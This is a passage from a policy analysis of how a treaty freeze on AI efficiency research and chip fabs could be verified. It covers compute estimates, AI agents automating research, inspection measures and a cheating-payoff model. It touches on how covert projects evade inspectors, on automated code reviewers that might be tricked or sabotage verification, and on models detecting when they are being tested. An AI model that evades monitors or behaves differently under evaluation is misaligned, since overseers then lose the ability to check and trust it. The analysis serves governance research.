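The main evidence against the claim that efficiency research needs little compute comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), by a group at MIT. They started from an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known innovations from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding published estimates for others still brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

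To find the rest, they trained Transformers of increasing size and did the same with the LSTM, the design the Transformer replaced. The Transformer's advantage grew as the models improved. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. They estimate a 352-fold advantage for the Transformer as developers first used it, extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets of about 10²² FLOP.

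A second gain that grew with scale came from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. Developers who followed an influential 2020 paper made their models too big for the amount of text they used, a mistake the "Chinchilla" study corrected in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from this correction at 3.7-fold for 2023 compute budgets. They can account for a total improvement of 3,360-fold, or nearly twelve doublings, and these two changes supply more than ten of them.

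A violator with few chips could still benefit from most of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues describe. They estimate that total progress could be only twentyfold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, but a single H100 could do that much computation in about ten seconds. Sixteen H100s, a cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, could reach the 2023 budget in their calculation within ten days at full speed. Future gains might appear only at much larger scales.

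Gundlach and colleagues also argue that limits on compute would hinder the discovery of new methods as well as their use, because the most valuable methods may look unremarkable in small experiments. Barnett's catalogue supports this for Chinchilla, whose experiments took about 10²³ FLOP, but not for the Transformer. The Transformer paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than one two-thousandth as much, and sixteen H100s could do that work in under an hour. The Transformer was the larger gain, but it took far less compute to find because it was already better at the scale its inventors could run. A small secret project would be less likely to find a method that looks worse at small scale and is better only at large scale, and nobody knows how many such methods remain.

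The MIT results also rest on a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters, and the total still falls short of the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5. The experiments did not cover the selection of training data, and the study stops at 2023, before developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error. Adam, from which AdamW descends, kept about the same advantage over an older optimizer at every scale tested. This minor result helps explain why Muon could move from a small contest to frontier models.

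### What laboratories spend on experiments

Companies spend billions of dollars on experiments, which is puzzling if eight chips can produce so many useful ideas. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only 9.6% went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for trial runs, artificial training data, basic research and models it never released.

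Two much smaller Chinese companies show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu used documents that MiniMax and Z.ai published before their stock-market listings. The documents cover twelve-month periods in 2024 and 2025. Final runs took 22.6% of the $141 million MiniMax spent and 12.3% of the $216 million Z.ai spent. These estimates have wide margins of error and measure spending, not FLOP. Chips often stand idle between experiments, so research accounts for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending.

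Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* attributes the spending partly to the need to test whether a method still works at scale. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that this need favours a freeze, because researchers who run such tests need more compute and are therefore easier to detect. But he adds that public evidence doesn't settle how much a shortage of compute holds back frontier research.

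The spending is poor evidence of what a violator would need. Companies in a race have the money to try many ideas at once, and they spend it. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. A violator whose rivals had stopped could work through the same ideas more slowly. But it would have fewer rivals to copy, which might make its research more expensive. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier save on experiments by learning from the leaders. MiniMax's figures fit this explanation, but Z.ai's do not.

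DeepSeek is the usual example of training a good model with little compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3's 2.8 million chip-hours of training with nearly 31 million for a Llama model that performed no better, even though American export controls had restricted DeepSeek to weaker chips. Some observers doubt DeepSeek's figure. DeepSeek also needed a lot of chips to develop its methods, even if they weren't the best ones. The experiments behind three of its own contributions to the model took more than 10²³ FLOP each, which is a lot by the standards of Barnett's list.

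MiniMax spent about $109 million on research compute other than final runs. At the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Denain and Wu assume for a chip, that would rent roughly 4,000 to 8,000 H100-class chips for a year, fewer than the 10,000 or so that satellites can find reliably. At the same prices, OpenAI's 2024 experiments would have needed at least 170,000. A secret project could therefore match the research of a small AI company like MiniMax without becoming visible from orbit, but a project of OpenAI's size would be harder to hide.

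### How many people could do the work

Estimates of the number of people who matter range from fewer than 150 to tens of millions, because they count different things. Scher and colleagues collected most of them in the notes to the MIRI draft:

| Estimate | Who it counts |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 150 | People whom David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, would trust with a huge compute budget to build a frontier model |
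| Hundreds | People whom many in the field consider critical to frontier development |
| About 5,000 | Technical staff at the top AI companies |
| About 70,000 | People who attend the top AI conferences |
| About 1 million | All employees of the main AI hardware companies |
| Millions to tens of millions | People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI |

The 5,000 comes from the contributor lists of six model reports, which total 2,708 names. Scher and colleagues nearly doubled that to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which don't publish enough for their contributors to be counted. The million consists mostly of people who have never designed a chip. For the top of the range, Scher and colleagues cite 8 million users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and 4.8 million students of one online course. Few of those people could improve on the best current methods.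 Scher later estimated that "thousands or tens of thousands" of people are relevant to frontier development.

Barnett's catalogue gives a different view because it records who made the discoveries. Companies produced 29 of the 36 innovations and universities seven. The work came from seven countries, mainly the United States. This suggests that important efficiency research is concentrated in firms that a government could list, with a minority outside them. The catalogue may exaggerate the concentration, since developers tend to cite their own colleagues' work. The speedrun is evidence against such concentration, because three students on a course improved a method that experts had been tuning for months, although by less than one percent.

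Efficiency research depends on fewer people than a count of programmers would suggest. How many people matter for verification depends on who is cheating. A government that wanted a secret laboratory might need only a few dozen of the several hundred leading specialists, and others might notice if they suddenly disappeared from public life. An agreement that had to stop every useful improvement would have to cover tens of thousands of people, including some who don't work for any company.

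A ban would also reduce the number of people willing to do the research. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level if governments made it a crime, though he calls the figure speculative. Fear of prison would deter companies and students, but it would have little effect on researchers whose own government had asked them to break the ban.

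### Automated research and the size of a secret project

Small research projects are easy to overlook even when nobody is hiding them. In 2025, contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun cut the record time by 20% in three months. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* notes that many of the improvements had not appeared outside the contest's code repository. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence agency to notice a large effort with many researchers and AI chips. They are less hopeful that it would notice a few people pursuing a different approach on ordinary hardware.

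A project big enough to matter used to need a large staff, any of whom might disclose it. That is changing as AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, take over part of the research. Anthropic said in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The figure is self-reported and based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. Also in September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities.

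Outside the laboratories, the speedrun offers evidence that anyone can inspect. METR found four records up to April 2026 that credited an AI agent alongside a person, none of them for a deep idea. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a larger trial, in which the AI company Prime Intellect let two agents work for two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. The agents made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips, equivalent to 42 chips running day and night. The better agent cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

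People intervened around 100 times, mostly to check on progress. The agents did well at tuning and combining methods that human contestants had published, but when Prime Intellect required them to come up with new ideas, they failed to improve on the baseline.

A later trial was larger overall, but each agent had fewer chips and less human help. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs by 18 models. Each run used one machine with eight H200s and no internet access. The best run took under nine days and cut the steps from 3,290 to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap to the best human result. The agents rediscovered months of human work without seeing it, but again none invented a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that techniques from this contest would help in training large models.

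Scher thinks that automation would make verification harder in some ways and easier in others. AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they are small enough for consumer hardware. But inspectors can watch an AI system much more closely than they could decently watch a person, though only if they know which chips it runs on.

A project on hidden chips that automated its research would use computing in place of paid researchers. The agents need chips for their experiments and more chips to run on. In Prime Intellect's later trial, the models ran elsewhere, and the agents reached them through the model developers' online services. A secret project would avoid such services because their records could expose it, so it would have to run its own copy of a capable model. It could download one such as Kimi K3, which is freely available and closed about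 half of the gap in that trial.

These extra chips would help inspectors only if they made the project large enough to find. Prime Intellect's first trial used an average of 42 chips, above the MIRI draft's limit of sixteen but far too few to find from orbit. At this scale, a violator who replaced twenty researchers with agents would remove twenty possible informants and add almost nothing that a satellite could see. Inspectors would have a better chance if agents had to run by the thousand, or if their ideas needed testing on clusters like those of the largest laboratories. For now, a violator would also still need people for new ideas, so a serious secret project would probably employ some of the specialists whom an intelligence agency would want to watch.

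## How a ban on efficiency research could be checked

Satellite images would show almost nothing of a secret project with a few dozen specialists and a few dozen chips. Inspectors would have to learn of it from the people involved, the code they write, or the large training runs that eventually use the results. Scher lists 28 measures that might help governments check that banned research had stopped, but he leaves open which research an agreement should ban.

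### Three violators and 28 measures

Scher considers three kinds of violator. A government might run a covert project with excellent security and its own hidden data centres. An established, publicly known developer that generally obeys the law, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, might go further than the rules allow. A rogue academic might continue the research with little money, perhaps for ideological reasons. Scher expects such researchers to progress slowly, if at all, unless they find an entirely new approach. Inspectors can negotiate access to a known developer, but they first have to discover that a covert project or a rogue researcher exists.

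He sorts the measures by what they target:

| Target | Measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblower rewards, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Code review, resident auditors, monitoring of work computers, registration of research plans |
| Chips in declared data centres | 5 | Review of training code and data, checks on what people ask AI models to do |
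| Spread of dangerous tools and knowledge | 3 | Keeping secret methods and research-capable models away from violators |

Five of the 28, including the whole last group, make a violation less likely but do not reveal one, so they are not verification in the usual sense.

Scher speculates that a criminal ban would cut frontier research to 1–10% of its former level. In a field of 10,000 researchers, inspectors would then have to find the equivalent of 100 to 1,000 still at work. He says the estimate depends on how credible enforcement is, so it isn't evidence that enforcement would work. The remaining research would also be the hardest to find, because employees of well-known companies would stop first.

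### What people could tell inspectors

Scher puts whistleblowers first among the measures against covert projects, because an insider can report what an experiment is for and a sensor can't detect that. He takes as his example the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He would add anonymous reporting channels, and asylum for informants and their families.

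Governments couldn't copy the American scheme unchanged, because it pays rewards out of penalties. Nobody is likely to collect a fine from a state that runs a secret laboratory, so the members of the agreement would have to fund the rewards themselves. Rewards should work best against a company or a large state project, where many people know enough to report it. Reuters learned of the Chinese EUV prototype from people with knowledge of the project, which involved thousands of engineers. A group of thirty, chosen for loyalty and living under guard, would have far fewer potential informants.

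Officials can use interviews to question people who would never come forward. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics or now work on closely related ones, and could track where they are employed. A specialist who left a university for an unidentified employer would attract attention. These measures would be most useful against a government that recruited known experts. They would miss students and self-taught researchers whom officials had not listed when the freeze began.

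The draft lets the researcher's home state oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. If that state runs the secret project, its own official will be listening while the witness decides what to say. Scher suggests better lie detection as an additional check, though he notes that scientists have not shown that polygraphs are reliable for screening.

A tip or a suspicious interview would normally lead to a search. Researchers keep notes, code and experimental records, so a search of the right place has a good chance of finding evidence. Scher proposes warrants from an international judge whom the host country has accepted. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a right to short-notice inspections at any facility in any member state, with no right of refusal. No member has ever used this right, so there is no record of how a powerful state would respond.

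Rogue researchers may be easier to find than the small size of their projects suggests. Scher expects that people who break the ban on principle might publish their results or organise events. Intelligence agencies could also look for unusual chip rentals and hiring. Someone who worked alone on a gaming computer and kept quiet would probably escape detection.

### Inside the declared laboratories

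The MIRI draft would allow existing AI companies to keep running their current models, so they would still own chips and employ engineers. Scher proposes that these companies declare themselves and accept monitoring.

The most familiar version is resident auditors, like the full-time inspectors the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor in an AI company could read plans, talk to staff and notice when a team's work didn't match its description. This would work for a developer that wants to stay broadly legal but is tempted to stretch the rules. However, an auditor wouldn't see what employees did at home or at an undeclared site. Good auditors would also be scarce, because anyone able to recognise an important new training method belongs to the same small group of specialists that auditors would need to watch.

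Scher prefers automated code review for most of this work. An AI system would screen all of an organisation's production and research code, and perhaps its experiment logs and documents. It would show inspectors only suspected violations, such as a new training algorithm. The system could read far more than any auditor and would also catch employees who broke the rules by accident.

However, inspectors would need proof that the review ran every time and covered all the code, including code on private laptops. They would also have to trust the reviewing system. Scher wants assurance that it is capable enough, that nobody can trick it, and that it is not trying to sabotage the verification.

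Several cheaper measures would support these two. Companies could register research plans in advance, which would make it hard to explain an unregistered experiment as a misunderstanding. Five or more employees from different divisions could regularly sign statements that no forbidden work was under way, much as American chief executives certify their companies' accounts. A company determined to break the ban would still submit these statements, but it would need more people to lie.

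Inspectors could also test the models. If chips and methods are both frozen, capabilities should stop rising, and a model that improves anyway suggests a violation. Scher says such a result could justify only further investigation. Researchers cannot reliably predict how capable a model will be from what went into it, and models can increasingly detect when somebody is testing them.

### Training methods that should not exist

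A secret method is most useful to a violator on a large cluster, and inspectors will probably be watching the large clusters. Scher therefore proposes that developers submit all the code they use for training on monitored chips, either for every run or for runs above some size. An automated reviewer would compare the techniques in the code with those known before the freeze. If it found a relevant technique that wasn't on record, somebody must have done forbidden research, even if inspectors never found the laboratory.

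This check would catch a covert project that experiments on its own few chips and then needs more computing power. To avoid it, the project's leaders would have to leave the discovery unused or train only on hidden hardware. The check would work best on methods like the Transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. It would also deter an established developer from using anything a rogue researcher published.

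Scher acknowledges that the check cannot catch a violator who does both the research and the training in secret data centres. Barnett found that about half of past innovations needed no more than eight H100s, so a very small secret data centre could be enough for the research.

Even on monitored clusters, inspectors would have to confirm that the code they read was the code that ran, and Scher says that methods for verifying what chips are doing still need significant development. Inspectors would also need a complete list of the methods companies were already using when the freeze began. Companies keep many of these methods secret, so a developer caught with an unfamiliar technique could claim to have used it for years. To prevent this, companies would have to disclose their trade secrets on the first day of the freeze.

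Existing models also need monitoring if they can do research on permitted chips. Classifiers could screen users' requests and the models' answers, though users might disguise the work. Because running a model takes relatively few chips, Scher thinks this monitoring would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster. Another option is to make chips run only approved models. Scher compares this to copy protection on digital media, which has a poor record.

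Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and he is unsure how easy it would be to verify a research freeze. He regards whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as the best tools against covert projects. Both would be somewhat less useful if AI systems took over the research.

### Experiments with more than one purpose

All these measures depend on inspectors being able to recognise forbidden research. The draft by Scher and colleagues exempts applied research only if it doesn't advance general abilities. The Research Controls division, which interprets the rules, would sort restricted work into "controlled" research, which governments monitor, and "prohibited" research, which they must prevent. The division could move the boundary between the two as circumstances changed.

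The same experiment can fall on either side of that boundary. If Anyone Builds It's *Article II*, a page of treaty definitions, includes data curation, or choosing what a model learns from, among the methods used to create frontier models. A safety team might remove texts about weapons so that the model can't help anyone build them. A product team might remove badly written pages so that the model's answers read better, and an efficiency researcher might remove pages that teach the model little, so that training takes fewer chips. All three would filter a collection of text, train small models on what was left and compare the results, and they could share most of their code.

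An inspector who read that code would know what the researchers did but would have to infer why. Their stated purpose would not settle whether the ban covered their work, because a filter written for safety might turn out to save compute.

The importance of some results becomes clear only later. A reviewer who saw the proposal for Muon, the optimizer from the NanoGPT speedrun, could reasonably have approved it as a hobby project. A rule strict enough to block Muon would have had to ban the whole speedrun. Scher concedes that the later effects of research are inherently difficult to predict.

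A list of approved methods removes much of the guesswork, because an inspector only has to check whether a method is on it. But safety and product teams would also have to wait for permission to train with anything new, and the list could not cover unfamiliar kinds of AI in advance. Scher and colleagues want to keep the option of restricting brain-inspired AI, genetic algorithms and other approaches if they seem likely to lead to superintelligence, which might bring some neuroscience under review.

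### Why a state might refuse inspectors

Even if governments solved these problems and agreed on what inspectors should look for, they might still not let inspectors in. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even when both sides would save money, because the inspections needed to prove compliance often reveal too much. They find the usual explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state could prove its honesty by allowing inspections.

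In their model, one state is tempted to arm and another monitors it. During each period, a secret attempt to arm succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the monitor detects it with probability τ. Leaving out the cost of the attempt, the first state will comply if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G

S is the value the deal creates by avoiding an arms race or war, and it is the most the monitor can offer as a reward. G is how much better off the first state would be if it armed successfully than if it were punished. The term in brackets is the chance that the first state loses the reward, either because its attempt to arm succeeds and the new weapon becomes obvious or because the monitor detects the attempt.

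For example, suppose G is five times S. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success in each period, the monitor must be able to detect about 44% of the attempts that don't succeed. If the chance of success rises to 15%, the required detection rate rises to 71%.

A second condition is that monitoring must not reveal so much about a state's weaknesses that the other state would rather attack, or build up its own arms, than keep the deal. If assurance requires more openness than is safe, no agreement is possible. Some agreement would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, if inspections revealed nothing of military value beyond compliance.

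Refusing inspection is weaker evidence of guilt than it appears, and Coe and Vaynman's most striking example is Iraq. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, and Coe and Vaynman think this contributed to the 2003 war.

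They also compare two possible nuclear bans, and the comparison closely fits chip factories and laboratories. Plants that produce the explosive material for bombs are typically large, few and slow, so inspectors need access to only a limited number of sites. Turning the material into a weapon is quick and small in scale, and a state could do it at many military bases and disguise it as conventional explosives testing, so a ban on that step needs much more intrusive monitoring.

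A ban on new fabs resembles the ban on production. Inspectors can learn much from equipment orders and satellite images without entering the country. Checking that a working fab makes no AI chips is more intrusive, because inspectors inside would see the production process, the share of chips that work and the designs of customers, who may include the armed forces. But inspectors mainly need to count and test chips, and the owner could withhold much of the rest.

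Evidence of a violation is much harder to separate from the secret itself in an AI laboratory than in a missile inspection, because an inspector who recognises a forbidden training method has learned it. Under the MIRI draft, the auditors would come from the United States and China. A researcher who made a forbidden discovery by accident would also have to report it to the Research Controls division, where every member state has a representative. Sharing the method this way would bring all of them closer to the capability that the agreement exists to prevent, though it is arguably fair, since a method that every government knows gives none of them a lead.

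Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, extend this argument to technologies with both military and civilian uses. They examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, and rated each on how easily an observer can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones and on its integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors need closer access when the uses are hard to distinguish, but close access exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely integrated.

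Vaynman and Volpe found that agreements were most difficult for technologies whose military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart and which were also widespread in other military and civilian activity. They call this combination the "dead zone", and it includes drones, cyber weapons and, from the 1970s, spacecraft. The United States and the Soviet Union repeatedly tried to ban anti-satellite weapons, but a craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and the United States feared what inspections would reveal. Vaynman and Volpe found only one agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, and it had serious verification problems. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology were also hard to tell apart, but the technology was separate from most other military and civilian activity, so states could accept intrusive inspections.

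Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges" for the same reasons. This is somewhat too pessimistic for a freeze on large training runs, because their concern is separating military AI from civilian AI, and a ban on all training above a certain size makes that distinction unnecessary. Their point holds for research. The MIRI draft permits specific applications and forbids general advances, so inspectors would have to separate two activities that use the same tools, inside organisations whose methods matter to both the economy and the armed forces.

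Fabs fit Vaynman and Volpe's scheme less neatly. Their study leaves out components and means of production, and they remark that most of the excluded technologies would count as both indistinguishable and highly integrated. Advanced chips are integrated, since phones, cars and weapons all use them, but how distinguishable a fab is depends on the rule. A new leading-edge plant, recognisable from its equipment, is easier to spot than a forbidden AI chip on a permitted production line. The mildest fab freeze therefore falls outside the dead zone, and a ban on making AI chips in a mixed factory is closer to it.

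Better technology might reduce the conflict between assurance and secrecy. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online publication on military affairs, proposes that monitoring systems should be "filterable", meaning that they separate the answer to the compliance question from all other information and let the inspected state verify what left the building. Scher's automated code review is an attempt at this. The article warns that even a series of narrow answers could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially to a rival that can analyse stored records later with better AI. It describes successful filtering against a hostile state as conjecture, even for the records of chip use it discusses. Research code would be harder to filter because the reviewer has to understand the method to judge it.

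### What American secrecy law has achieved

American law has two precedents for restricting ideas that private citizens come up with on their own. The first is the Atomic Energy Act's "born secret" doctrine, which covers nuclear weapons information. In 1979 the US government used it to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Goodale (1979), in *‘Born Classified’*, pointed out that on the government's theory it did not have to show that anyone had classified or leaked the information.

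A court granted the order, one of the few American decisions ever to forbid a publication in advance, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. The government later dropped the case as moot, and the magazine ran the article. According to the description of DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues' *Born Secret* (1981), the journalist had put the design together from unclassified material. The law delayed publication but couldn't prevent a determined outsider from working out the secret.

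The failure did limited damage because readers of Morland's article still needed plutonium or highly enriched uranium to build a weapon. Training an AI model similarly requires chips, but a leaked paper on more efficient training reduces the number needed, which weakens the physical barrier that is supposed to limit the damage from leaks.

The second precedent is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to reveal the invention if it judges disclosure "detrimental to national security" (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). At the end of fiscal year 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to the nonprofit's *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Officials had imposed 356 orders that year, up from 45 in 2020, and rescinded 40.

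Most orders concern inventions with government involvement. But the Federation of American Scientists (2017) reported that 39 of the 132 new orders in 2017 were imposed on private inventors in whose work the government had no property interest. It also found that officials renew most orders each year.

The government has run this system of patent secrecy orders for more than seventy years. Outsiders can't judge whether it has kept useful technology from rivals, since the government doesn't publish its current criteria, as the Federation of American Scientists notes. The orders also apply only to inventors who seek a patent, so they don't reach a researcher who posts a training trick online or keeps it for private use.

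Cryptography had many users outside government, and controls on it at best delayed the technology. Scher and colleagues count hundreds of secrecy orders on patents in the field, and American export rules treated cryptographic techniques as military goods until 1996. Ordinary phones and web browsers now encrypt their traffic.

Both precedents concern disclosure, so they support only the weakest form of research freeze, a ban on publication. The American government continued to use and develop the nuclear knowledge it kept secret, and it did not have to prove to rivals that it was enforcing its secrecy laws. A freeze on the research itself would require governments to stop their own scientists from making discoveries and to prove to one another that they had done so.

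### Repression and the suppression of science

A government could also use the system for checking a research freeze to control its scientists for other reasons. Each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explained the rules to them and punished violations. Inspectors might follow researchers' careers, monitor their work computers and review their papers before publication. Scher himself warns of political repression, excessive surveillance and the suppression of legitimate research. He adds that well-meaning officials could do similar damage by applying vague rules badly.

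The fear that such powers spread has historical support. Galison's *Secrecy in Three Acts* describes American secrecy law as a ratchet, covering first troop positions, then a whole field of physics, and eventually almost all of government and civil society. The MIRI draft's power to redefine restricted research could allow the same kind of expansion.

In the United States, the restrictions would also face a constitutional challenge. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects model algorithms but not weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. They call the classification of AI research "a classic prior restraint", an order that forbids speech before it occurs. American law might therefore let the government restrict a finished model more easily than a paper on how to train one cheaply, and a research freeze would need to stop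 such papers.

Defenders reply that the freeze can be narrow and the inspections limited. The draft permits and encourages research on applications, and calls for proportionate penalties and, where possible, confidentiality. Scher regards whistleblower programmes as minimally invasive and wants automated systems to protect privacy by default, with humans looking only when something seems wrong.

Scher and colleagues also offer gentler precedents. In 1975, biologists at the Asilomar conference agreed to voluntary guidelines that prohibited certain especially dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. From 1994, the International Science and Technology Center helped former Soviet nuclear scientists find peaceful work so they would have less reason to sell their skills. An AI agreement could pay researchers to do other work before threatening them with prison. MIRI's researchers would accept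 considerable restrictions on research because they expect superintelligence to cause a catastrophe.

The defence is fairly convincing for large companies, which already log what employees do on their computers and review code automatically. It is much weaker in a country without independent courts or a free press, where the government that promises the safeguards may itself abuse the powers. An international inspectorate could verify that such a government had stopped its efficiency research but still have no authority over how it treated the researchers.

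Searching for rogue individuals would harm civil liberties the most, because it would extend surveillance from declared workplaces to private computers and conversations. Scher expects these people to make the least progress. At first, negotiators could therefore leave out most surveillance of private life at fairly low risk. The risk would grow if better methods, or capable AI systems on consumer hardware, let one person do what now takes a laboratory.

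## When cheating pays: a model of both freezes

Inspectors would miss some violations of either freeze, and probably far more in research than in chip production. Whether a government, company or researcher would cheat depends on the gain from cheating, the loss if caught, and the chance of being caught. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) dates the first serious attempts to analyze such decisions mathematically to the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of arms inspections. A very simple model is enough to compare the two freezes.

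### The formula

Suppose a party to the agreement is considering a secret project. The party pays a cost K whatever happens. If nobody discovers the project before it succeeds, the party gains G. If somebody discovers it in time, the party gains nothing and suffers a penalty P. K, G and P are in the same unit, such as dollars, and complying has a payoff of zero.

T is the number of years the project needs before it pays off, and r is the discovery rate per year. At a constant rate, a project lasts 1/r years on average before somebody discovers it, so a rate of 0.5 means an average of two years. The chance that it survives undiscovered for all T years is e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718. The chance of discovery in time, D, is the remainder:

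D = 1 − e^(−rT)

The violator gets G with probability 1 − D and suffers P with probability D, so cheating pays on average when

(1 − D)G − DP > K

If K is zero, this is the same as Avenhaus's general rule for arms control treaties, under which a state will comply if its chance of escaping detection is below 1/(1 + G/P). Inspectors then have to catch more than half of all violations when the gain equals the penalty, and more than 90% when the gain is nine times the penalty.

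Discovery matters only if it comes early enough. In the formula, T is the "critical time", the term *Timely inspection and deterrence* uses for the longest delay in detection that still lets an agreement meet its objectives.

### Three invented cases

Nobody has measured r for a treaty that doesn't exist. The values of r and T below are invented, and K is zero throughout.

| Secret project | r per year | T in years | D | Smallest penalty that deters |
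|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading-edge fab | 1 | 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% of G |
| Efficiency research on a few chips | 0.05 | 2 | 9.5% | 9.5 times G |
| Efficiency research that also needs large experiments | 0.3 | 4 | 70% | 0.43 times G |

The penalty needed to deter small-scale research is about 1,400 times as large, relative to the gain from cheating, as the penalty needed to deter a fab. A penalty many times larger than a fab would require would therefore do almost nothing to deter small-scale research.

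D depends only on the product of r and T, so a slow project is risky even when discovery in any one year is unlikely. For the fab, the high discovery rate matters more than the long building time. If the violator could finish in two years instead of five, a penalty of 16% of G would still deter it. If building took five years but r were only 0.05, the penalty would have to be 3.5 times G. The high rate is plausible because a fab leaves many traces, from equipment orders to staff.

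The 0.7% figure is uncertain because it assumes that we know r. Suppose there is a one in twenty chance that the violator can hide a fab completely. D then falls to about 94%, and the necessary penalty rises to 6% of G, nearly nine times as much. That penalty is still small, but the claim that a fab will almost certainly be discovered depends on how confident we are that the violator can't hide one completely.

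For research on a few chips, the result depends almost entirely on the low discovery rate. At 0.05 a year, a project would last twenty years on average before anybody noticed, and this one needs only two. If it needed four, the penalty would still have to be 4.5 times G to deter cheating.

Large experiments help inspectors by making the project easier to see and slower. In the invented numbers, visibility matters more. Raising r from 0.05 to 0.3 while leaving T at two years lowers the penalty from 9.5 to 1.2 times G, and doubling T to four years as well lowers it to 0.43. The rate might be higher still in declared data centres. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares an unapproved training run under on-site inspection to a plane trying to leave a runway unseen by air traffic control. If that is right and r is 1, a penalty of 2% of G would be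 enough. But the comparison assumes that inspectors know about the site, and a violator with a hidden cluster would face the lower rate.

Governments also need time to act on a discovery, and the delay does more harm when the project is short. If they took a year to agree that a violation had occurred and respond to it, they could act in time only on discoveries made at least a year before the project ended. The necessary penalty would rise from 0.7% to 1.9% of G for the fab, and would double to 19.5 times G for small-scale research.

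The Chinese EUV prototype gives a very rough check on these rates. It became public about six years into the effort, which suggests a detection rate of about 0.17 a year, far below the invented rate for a fab. But the project would need nine to eleven years to reach working chips, so D would be about 80%, and a penalty of 20–30% of G would deter it. A single case can't establish a rate, and there were no treaty inspectors and no obligation to declare the project. It does show how a long project can make up for a low detection rate.

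Setting K to zero favours the violator, much more for fabs than for research. With D at 99.3%, a violator that risked $20 billion on a secret fab, roughly the price of one of TSMC's in Arizona, would need a gain of nearly $3 trillion to break even, even with no penalty. It would need less if it could keep the building and use it for permitted chips. With D at 9.5% and no penalty, a research project that cost $109 million, as MiniMax's experiments did, would break even with a gain of $120 million.

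### What the violator would gain

The table measures each penalty against G, the gain from that violation, but G is not the same for a fab and for a training method. A fab produces chips, while a method is useful only when someone runs it on chips. A violator who has only sixteen chips may have little use for a method that makes them do the work of 48. If a secret method is worth only 5% of what a secret fab would be worth, the penalty needed to deter the research falls to about half the value of the fab, which is still about seventy times the penalty needed to deter the fab. The value of a secret method depends mainly on how many chips its owner can use without inspectors watching, and on how long the gains can accumulate.

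Secrets also leak, which shortens the violator's lead. If a method gives its owner an advantage only until it leaks, and it leaks at a rate of 0.5 a year, the advantage lasts two years on average. A violator who had hoped for ten years would gain a fifth as much, and the penalty needed for deterrence would fall in proportion. A leak may also expose the project. However, it would spread the forbidden method to everyone else and make it easier for them to cheat.

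The formula also treats success as all or nothing. In one of Avenhaus's models, the violator's gain grows steadily with the time before detection, which better fits research that yields one small improvement after another. A laboratory that inspectors close after eighteen months may already have used several improvements. But other governments may still be able to punish a violator after its project succeeds, unless the project has made the violator too powerful to punish. A company that secretly trained a slightly better model could still pay a fine years later.

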